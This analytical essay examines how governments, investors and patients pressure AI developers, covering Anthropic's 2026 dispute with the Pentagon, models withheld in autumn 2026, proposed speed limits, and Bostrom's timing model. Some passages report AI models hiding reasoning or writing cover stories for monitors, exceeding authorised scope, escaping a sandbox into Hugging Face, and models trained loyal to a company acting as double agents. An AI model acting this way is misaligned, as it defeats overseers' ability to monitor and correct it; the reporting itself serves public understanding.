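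Under the two supply chain laws, the government can punish a company for its usage limits by refusing to buy from it, but it can't force the company to deploy. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government needs (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*). This threat would be weak against a sole developer, because a government that excluded the only superhuman system from its military would mostly harm itself.

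The government would therefore have more reason to use the Defense Production Act. Past governments have used the act to put their own orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear whether the act can make a company sell on terms it rejects. In Anthropic's case, the government would only have had to strike out two contract clauses, because the model was already on government systems. If Claude then refused to help with surveillance, somebody would have to retrain it. A court can order reluctant engineers to do that, but it would struggle to tell whether they had done it well.

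The US government did not ask for frontier models to be deployed everywhere in 2026, and it could use export controls to keep a sole developer's system in the country. The developer might then have to deploy the system throughout the government while being unable to sell it to a hospital in Germany.

### How much governments use AI

Official counts show that government use of generative AI was growing fast from a low base before 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found 282 uses at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. One "use" can be a small trial or a tool for a whole department, so the count is a poor measure of how much work AI was doing. The British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant based on OpenAI's models, for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of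 26 minutes a day. But people are not very good at estimating how much time they save, and a separate evaluation at Britain's trade department found no solid evidence that productivity had improved.

Trump's February order also inadvertently tested how much American agencies depended on one developer. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury removed it within a week, and the health, veterans' and homeland security departments moved to cut off their staff's access too. The health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it may not have known what would stop working. The speed of the removal suggests that civilian agencies could replace Claude or do without it.

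The Pentagon was more dependent on Anthropic. It had called the company a danger to its operations and gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. But the military still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", referring to that war.

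### Relying on the leader for protection from the leader

The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that a state could come to depend on a single AI company for its defence, even against that company. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, a government will need AI to find software flaws before attackers do, detect fraud too fast for human auditors, and stop hostile drones. As long as several companies have similar models, the government can buy protection from one company against misuse of another's models.

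But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company only a few months ahead could build an AI that no other company's system, and no ordinary institution, could defend against. The government would then be relying "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the copies working in the police and army would be double agents. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

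Events have largely supported the early part of this argument. In the spring, the NSA and Germany's central bank wanted Mythos Preview, or something like it, for defence. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also supports the claim about competition. Hegseth could threaten the company because, as he told Amodei, he had other vendors.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the best system stops 95 of every 100 serious attacks on government networks and the second-best stops 90. A government that gives up the best system will suffer 10 successful attacks instead of 5, which is bad but tolerable in a dispute over principle. If the second-best system stops only 40, the government will suffer 60 instead of 5. It can still threaten to give up the best system, but the developer has little reason to believe the threat.

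However, a government can also use force, because the company's staff, offices and data centres are subject to the police of the country they are in. In June, a single US government order made Anthropic's two best models unavailable worldwide. The government and the company would therefore depend on each other at first, and a company that tried to exploit the government's dependence could lose its chips or see its executives jailed long before it had its own weapons. The argument requires a lead so large that force no longer works, which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

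A government can more easily force a company to stop than force it to protect anyone. The US government could shut down Fable 5 because older Claude models and OpenAI's models were still running. It could not have shut the model down if its own networks had needed Fable 5 to keep working that week. The government has its best chance to control the developer before it depends on the system, when the danger still looks hypothetical.

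The government could also insist on having its own copy. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies of Claude on military systems, and that the Pentagon could test each one before using it. This removes the simplest form of blackmail, in which a company threatens to switch off a country's defences. But training could still have made the model loyal to the company, and testers with weaker tools might miss it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That was a weak reason to exclude Claude in 2026, but it would be a serious one if the model were far more capable than anything the government could test it with.

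The copy also goes out of date. If the developer's capability doubles every two months, a government with a six-month-old copy would be defending itself with a system one eighth as capable as the company's own. Regular updates would close the gap, but the government would have to trust each one. Executive Order 14409 would not help if the company kept its system internal, because the order's 30 days of access come before a release to partners.

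Countries without a leading developer already face much of this. When the June order took effect, their banks and power companies lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though they had no dispute with Anthropic. These countries can't threaten to seize an American company's data centres, and either the developer or the US government can cut them off. OpenAI has since announced cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which give these governments a second supplier, but one that is also American.

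Planned Obsolescence considers keeping several companies at the same level, so that no government has to rely on one. But a tight race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. The Pentagon gave Anthropic's competitors money and experience that may help them keep up when it moved its classified work to them, though it moved the work for other reasons. It could do so only because they were already close enough to Anthropic to take over.

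## Models held back in autumn 2026, and what that costs

In June 2026 the US government decided which customers could have the newest frontier models. In the autumn the developers held models back themselves. OpenAI dropped a release it had planned for October, and Google announced a model that most people couldn't use. In November Anthropic said it had paused general release of new frontier models and would delay training its next generation. Anthropic was selling shares at the same time, so it had to tell investors how it makes money and how much it has promised to spend.

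### What each company kept back

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *AI #188*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the decision to alignment failures. OpenAI instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper model that it pitched as approaching Astra's quality. By 26 November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

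A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, and it is also a poor product. A company that asks an AI agent to tidy one database doesn't want it looking through the payroll. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it could refuse customers a model that worked well.

Google's case is less clear. At the end of September it announced Gemini 4 Argon with strong benchmark scores and a low price but no general access, which Mowshowitz blamed on bad marketing. A month later Argon was still in its evaluation period, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Google was not out of the market for long, because by late November people outside the company were using another model, Gemini Neon, and liked it.

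Anthropic made the broadest commitment. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its classifiers catch misuse better, which has delayed some launches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Scripps News reports that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. So the pause was either fairly new when Amodei described it on 30 November or loose enough to allow updates.

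| What the company held back | What customers could use meanwhile | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra released |
| Gemini 4 Argon, at first | Older Gemini models | Gemini Neon released |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Paused until classifiers improve |
| Training of Anthropic's next generation | The same models | Due to start in January at the earliest |

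### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people in those debates wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

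The employees' main fear is losing control of the models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat whenever cheating scores better. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

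If the sources are right, keeping a model internal protects the public from malicious customers but not from the model itself. Scripps News reports that models have already broken into other companies during testing. In the best-known case, according to Inc. Russia, a group of OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, escaped their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

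OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility "starts in training" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also mentioned a delay in pretraining a recent model. Neither company denied that the debate was happening.

The report is still weak evidence about how widespread these views are. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, so two dozen people would be about 0.5% of its staff, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither company. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to contact a journalist. "Familiar with the debates" can mean that someone took part in them or only heard about them from a colleague. Mills could not test the models herself, and readers can't tell which claims come from people who had tested them. The number of sources does make it unlikely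 that one disgruntled employee invented the story.

Mills writes that some people see a solution in keeping frontier intelligence inside the top companies and letting outsiders use it only through products for business, science and other fields. This is close to the exclusive internal use that Stix and colleagues described, though its supporters are motivated by caution rather than ambition. Outsiders would struggle to tell which motive a company had, since one keeping its best model for its own advantage would behave in much the same way and could give the same explanation.

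### Amodei's delay

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and set up computing systems that better protect the weights from theft. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

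He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If the nearest rival is three months behind, losing six weeks halves the lead. But customers won't notice the delay until the model would have gone on sale, probably some months into 2027. The pause on general release costs Anthropic money now, while the training delay mostly puts its future position at risk.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. If the company finished such a model every three months, each one would have 77 days to help build its successor instead of 91, or 15 per cent less. Research would slow by less than that, because the previous model would keep working during the wait. Two weeks is a very mild limit on recursive self-improvement, though it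 gives staff some time to study a model before they rely on it.

### The laws Amodei wants

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He instead wants a federal law with five elements.

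Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

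The rules on internal deployment matter most for a sole developer because, unlike the executive order of June 2026, they would apply even if the developer never released the model.

But evaluators can only report what a company lets them see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the existing commitments have already fallen short, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and have not given evaluators everything an employee would see. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He complains that Amodei never says whether he would support a pause that covered every country, including China. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection depends on China and how much on his confidence that Anthropic can manage the risks.

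### Altman's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company. It makes two main proposals, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The first is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its AI passes each of a series of capability thresholds. The second is to set limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.

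Amodei proposes thresholds too, but under his plan AI could keep getting smarter as long as safety kept up. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, so under its rule a sole developer could have an excellent safety record and still have to stop. Investors would like that rule less than Amodei's because it could limit how capable the product becomes.

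To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

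A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and counts tokens the same way. But it describes what a model learned in pretraining. A company could stay within a perplexity threshold and still make the model much more capable with reinforcement learning, which Mills lists among the causes of the recent rapid progress. Regulators could use perplexity to decide when to examine a model, but they would need other tests to know what it can do.

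In an essay, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Brockman said in an interview, reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. The essay also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The next day, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 (ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026)). Altman's statement is compatible with the essay, but customers who hear it will expect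 OpenAI to release the models.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows about the pressure

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Most customers pay by usage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provide about a quarter of the revenue, and that Anthropic warns large customers could cut their spending or leave.

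The third quarter gives some idea of how much this revenue depends on having the best new model. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter, but revenue had grown by roughly 145 per cent the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed mainly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI had an impressive one, and he expected it to recover with Opus 5.5. Growth would probably have slowed somewhat anyway, since no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. Still, when a company charges by use, its revenue suffers quickly if customers prefer a rival.

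At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week in revenue. If a withheld model would have raised that by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic had roughly $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it sold any shares to the public, so it could cover that many times over. It would lose more, about $3.4 billion a year, if 5 per cent of its revenue moved permanently to a rival during the delay. A sole developer could ignore most of this second cost because its customers would have no comparable alternative.

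Future spending puts more pressure on Anthropic. It has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half falls due by the end of 2030. That is a little over $100 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue is $67 billion before any other costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one agreement, with Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December. Anthropic must also pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $250 billion or so, whether or not it uses the capacity it has reserved. It can comfortably survive a short delay, but it has committed to growing for years.

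A company that pauses a release still pays for the chips, and it can use them for its own research. Anthropic tells investors that this research is going very fast. In September, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures exaggerate the gain, because more code isn't necessarily more progress. For example, Anthropic has since cut Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

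The company also warns in the prospectus that its use of AI for research may make its models advance faster than its safety work (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). Yet Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" on AI research as the core of its business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A month after the company told investors this, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on the same process. If Congress agreed, the limit would also bind Anthropic's rivals, removing the main reason Anthropic gives investors for going fast.

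Investors are also paying for deployment in nearly every field. Anthropic's estimate of the value of knowledge work done worldwide in 2025 implies a market of about $40 trillion (Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*). Its current revenue is less than 0.2% of that. A shareholder who accepts this estimate can tolerate limits on hacking and dangerous biology, but not a decision to keep Claude out of law, finance and medicine.

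Shareholders have little formal power to object. The seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. This is roughly the governance Karnofsky wanted for Magma, provided the founders want to be cautious. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and leave its employees poorer.

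### One good day on the stock market

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest flotation on record. The shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). This rise alone does not show that investors reward restraint.

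But attentive investors may already have known about the delay. Anthropic disclosed in October that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). That may have been a different delay, though Anthropic's spokesperson also mentioned a pretraining delay in the Axios report on 24 November.

Other news was also moving AI shares. According to Mowshowitz, the market had fallen so far in November that President Trump intervened to have Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Anthropic's value had dropped from $2 trillion on its first day to around $1.3 trillion, and shares often rebound after losing a third of their value.

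An analyst would subtract the part of the rise that the wider market explains to isolate the effect of the announcement. Suppose comparable shares rose 6 per cent that day and Anthropic's usually move one and a half times as much. The market would then account for 9 of the 15.9 percentage points. But after less than two weeks of trading, nobody has a reliable estimate of that ratio. The remaining points would still reflect the whole essay, including proposals for laws that might burden Anthropic's rivals.

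Investors did not punish the company heavily for a six-week delay, which is mild evidence that a developer can afford a delay of that length. They might react very differently to a year-long delay. In late October, some investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of an event where it disclosed some financial details.

### Whether restraint protects the companies already ahead

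Critics say the leading AI companies ask for strict rules to keep out start-ups, which can't afford the auditors and lawyers that a frontier company can. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to support pacing the frontier, critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture and asked why the companies didn't slow down by themselves. After Amodei's September essay, China's *Global Times* accused him of trying to use "regulatory monopolies" to preserve American dominance. Others saw marketing ahead of the flotation, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

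Altman has acknowledged part of the problem. He said it was hard to find a way of slowing down that neither looked like collusion nor let the biggest developers close the market to competitors. He also suspected that some people were, knowingly or not, using real risks to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. He runs one of those companies, so he is well placed to notice this but also has an interest in the outcome.

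Amodei replies that the rules can exempt small firms. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, he points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply certain provisions only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. The rules could also weigh heavily on companies just above the threshold. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take about a tenth of such a company's revenue, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law, and a company that only wanted protection would not ask for that.

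The charge of protecting incumbents fits some of these measures better than others. When Anthropic delays its own training, it gives rivals six weeks to catch up, which weakens its position unless the delay persuades Congress to impose lasting rules on everyone. Capability thresholds could protect the leaders much more. If a sole developer passed a threshold before the law took effect, or was the only company able to prove its safeguards, it could keep selling while everyone else had to stop below the threshold. The law would make the public safer from careless rivals but also lengthen the monopoly, and it would be difficult to get one effect without the other.

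### Withstood or only postponed

OpenAI only postponed a release. It refused to sell a model that had failed its tests, then released a more advanced version less than two months after the refusal became public. That is a reasonable way to treat a faulty product. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent but less useful in several ways than what came before, so customers may not have gained much from it. But OpenAI never had to decide whether to withhold a model indefinitely because of what it could do when working as intended, which is a harder choice.

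Anthropic may have done more, though it is too early to tell. It launched Opus 5.5 soon after Amodei first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after such calls. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had also told investors in its prospectus that it would not pace the frontier alone. But on 30 November it slowed down alone, at least for six weeks. If Anthropic still holds back its strongest model next spring, while customers leave for OpenAI and Google, it will have withstood serious pressure. If it announces in January that its classifiers are good enough, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered its standard, much as in June 2026.

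Each of the three companies kept selling models close to the best available, which removed most of its customers' pressure to release the ones it withheld. A sole developer could do the same, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini.

The companies have done much less to resist the pressure to use their models internally. Anthropic's researchers have to wait only 14 days, while its customers must wait until its classifiers improve. This makes some sense, since its staff are less likely than the public to build a weapon with the model. It also means the gap between what Anthropic can use and what everyone else can buy will probably grow while the release pause lasts.

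## Medicine: the cost of delay and the limits on adoption

A patient with a fatal disease has more to lose from a delayed model than Anthropic, which loses revenue. In his September 2026 essay asking AI companies to slow down, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A sole developer of superhuman AI would hear stories like this every day, including from some of its staff. Patients can say that people are dying while the system sits unused, even though they can't outbid a bank or issue orders like a government.

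### Fifty thousand lives a month

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 164,000 a day. If a system could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a day's delay would lead to about 1,640 preventable deaths, and a month's delay to about 50,000.

One per cent is modest next to the prediction in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of ingenuity holds biology back more than a shortage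 of equipment, and that huge numbers of virtual biologists, designing experiments for robots or people to carry out, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1990 it was one of thousands of neglected ideas, most of which would have led nowhere, and its promise is easier to see in hindsight. The tenfold speed-up is also a guess, as Amodei acknowledges. And patients wait a long time even after a scientific breakthrough. The first treatment that uses CRISPR won approval in late 2023, about eleven years after scientists showed that the tool could cut DNA wherever they chose.

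The figure of 50,000 lives also depends on the assumption that releasing the system risks no larger loss. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a month's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 1 in 160,000. If the system could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 1,600. Both reductions are small, and anyone who thinks superhuman AI has even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone should expect a month of good safety work to achieve a larger one.

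### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most careful case for hurrying despite such risks. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as *x*, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies

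(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Suppose the risk starts at *p* and shrinks at a continuous yearly rate *r*, while *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best wait in years is

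*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With a risk of 20 per cent that halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. By then the risk is down to 3.4 per cent, and beyond that point people would lose more years to ordinary deaths than they would gain in safety.

This formula overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1 in 40, which gives the right average lifespan but would mean about 205 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The two differ because most people alive today will die decades from now, not at a steady rate starting this year. The actual death rate is about 0.75 per cent, and using it in the same formula makes the waits considerably longer. The third column below comes from the tables in *Optimal Timing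 for Superintelligence*, and the fourth uses the 0.75 per cent rate.

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 5% | 90% | 8.2 months | 1.2 years |
| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

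The waits in the last column are slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. With Bostrom's calculation corrected, the developer in the 20 per cent case with the risk halving each year would launch at a risk of about 1 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent. If safety research achieves nothing, however, waiting is pointless, and Bostrom's case for launching at once still holds.

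In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is usually to build a superhuman system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help them.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Nobody has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But a single dominant developer has no competitor to end the pause, and Bostrom worries that it might keep postponing deployment forever. The people in charge might be neither old nor sick, and each new group could find its own reasons for delay. On this view, a monopolist might feel too little pressure to deploy.

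Others in charge might deploy too early. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should prefer an earlier launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a selfish person who values survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. An ill chief executive with a superhuman system would therefore have a personal reason to risk everyone else's life by deploying it early.

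### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now. If it included everyone who might live in the future, a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a very long delay. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. He also leaves open how likely ordinary medicine or weaker AI is to slow ageing first, although he agrees this could push the best launch date back considerably.

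In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a developer takes such a risk. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the doubt is reasonable, since a developer would be taking the risk for everybody, unlike the heart patient in Bostrom's analogy, who chooses surgery for himself.

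Haggstrom fears that people like Amodei will take the paper as a guide. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Amodei's company, Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". A summary isn't an endorsement, and Anthropic has since delayed a model. But the moral argument for speed could come from inside the company as well as from patients.

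### Three speeds

A different objection is that releasing a system doesn't cure anyone by itself. Some computer scientists expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In their account, researchers first invent methods, such as language models. Companies then build applications, such as a program that drafts a hospital's discharge letters. Finally, people adopt the applications and change how they work. A sudden breakthrough in methods can leave the other two stages almost as slow as before. Factory owners got little out of electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

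These limits are tightest where mistakes can kill patients. One widely used American program, made by the medical records company Epic, warned doctors about sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. After a few failures like this, it makes sense for a hospital to test every program itself before using it.

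A superhuman system would probably not make that mistake. People who hold this view mostly don't consider superintelligence, because they don't find the concept coherent. Their evidence comes from tools that other people had to install, check and learn to use, so it's good evidence of how hospitals behave but weaker evidence of how a superhuman system could help them change.

Slow adoption does not by itself reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. Suppose hospitals take ten years to adopt a system fully, and that it then prevents 1 per cent of deaths. If its release is delayed by a month, every stage of adoption happens a month later. The extra deaths still add up to about 50,000, but they are spread over the ten years. The delay causes fewer deaths only if something else is holding up adoption. For example, a hospital that must spend two years replacing its computer records before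 it can use the system is not held back if the developer waits a month, provided the hospital starts that work now.

### A diagnostic tool and a new drug

Software that reads medical scans can reach the American market quickly. Its maker usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is about as safe and effective as a product already on sale. The process often takes around five months, and the maker can often use old scans instead of following new patients.

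A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to approval. Human trials take six or seven of those years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. The FDA's final review takes about a year, or eight months for a priority drug. So even if the agency approved every application immediately, patients would get most new drugs only about a year sooner.

Finding out whether a diagnostic tool helps people takes much longer than getting it approved. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored the scans, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists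 did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

Some cancers found by screening would never have done any harm, so finding more of them isn't enough. The researchers therefore waited another two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was good enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die. A superhuman scan reader could have found more tumours, but the researchers would still have had to wait two years to see which ones it had missed.

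### AI in front of patients

The evidence for chatbots in ordinary consultations is more recent and less conclusive. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of about 40,000 patient visits. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study would need to be larger, or to concentrate on sicker patients, to show whether the assistant saves lives. The evidence is also less conclusive because OpenAI helped run the test of its own product.

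Patients can consult an AI without going through a clinic. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. No hospital has adopted AI nearly as fast, and a developer with a superhuman system could reach the same people within days. It is less clear whether the system would help them. In a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

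Users left out important symptoms or misread the replies. The models in that study are now old, and a superhuman system should be much better at asking the right follow-up question. But the study is a reason to be cautious about test scores, because a developer could truthfully say that its model diagnoses better than any doctor and still be wrong about how many people that would save.

Doctors have mostly started by using AI for paperwork such as billing codes, where a mistake is less likely to harm a patient. In an American Medical Association survey, 66 per cent of doctors said they used AI at work in 2024, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, but only about 12 per cent used it to help with diagnosis.

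### Adoption outside the hospital

Other businesses face fewer rules than hospitals, but they are also adopting AI gradually. About 22 per cent of American firms used it in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, 80 per cent of firms would use it in about ten years, although new technologies often spread faster once a fair number of firms have them.

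Large companies have adopted AI sooner. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, against 27 per cent a year before. The two surveys cover different things, so the gap between 22 and 40 per cent doesn't measure how far small firms are behind. Although use increased, only 37 per cent of all companies in McKinsey's survey reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had barely changed in a year.

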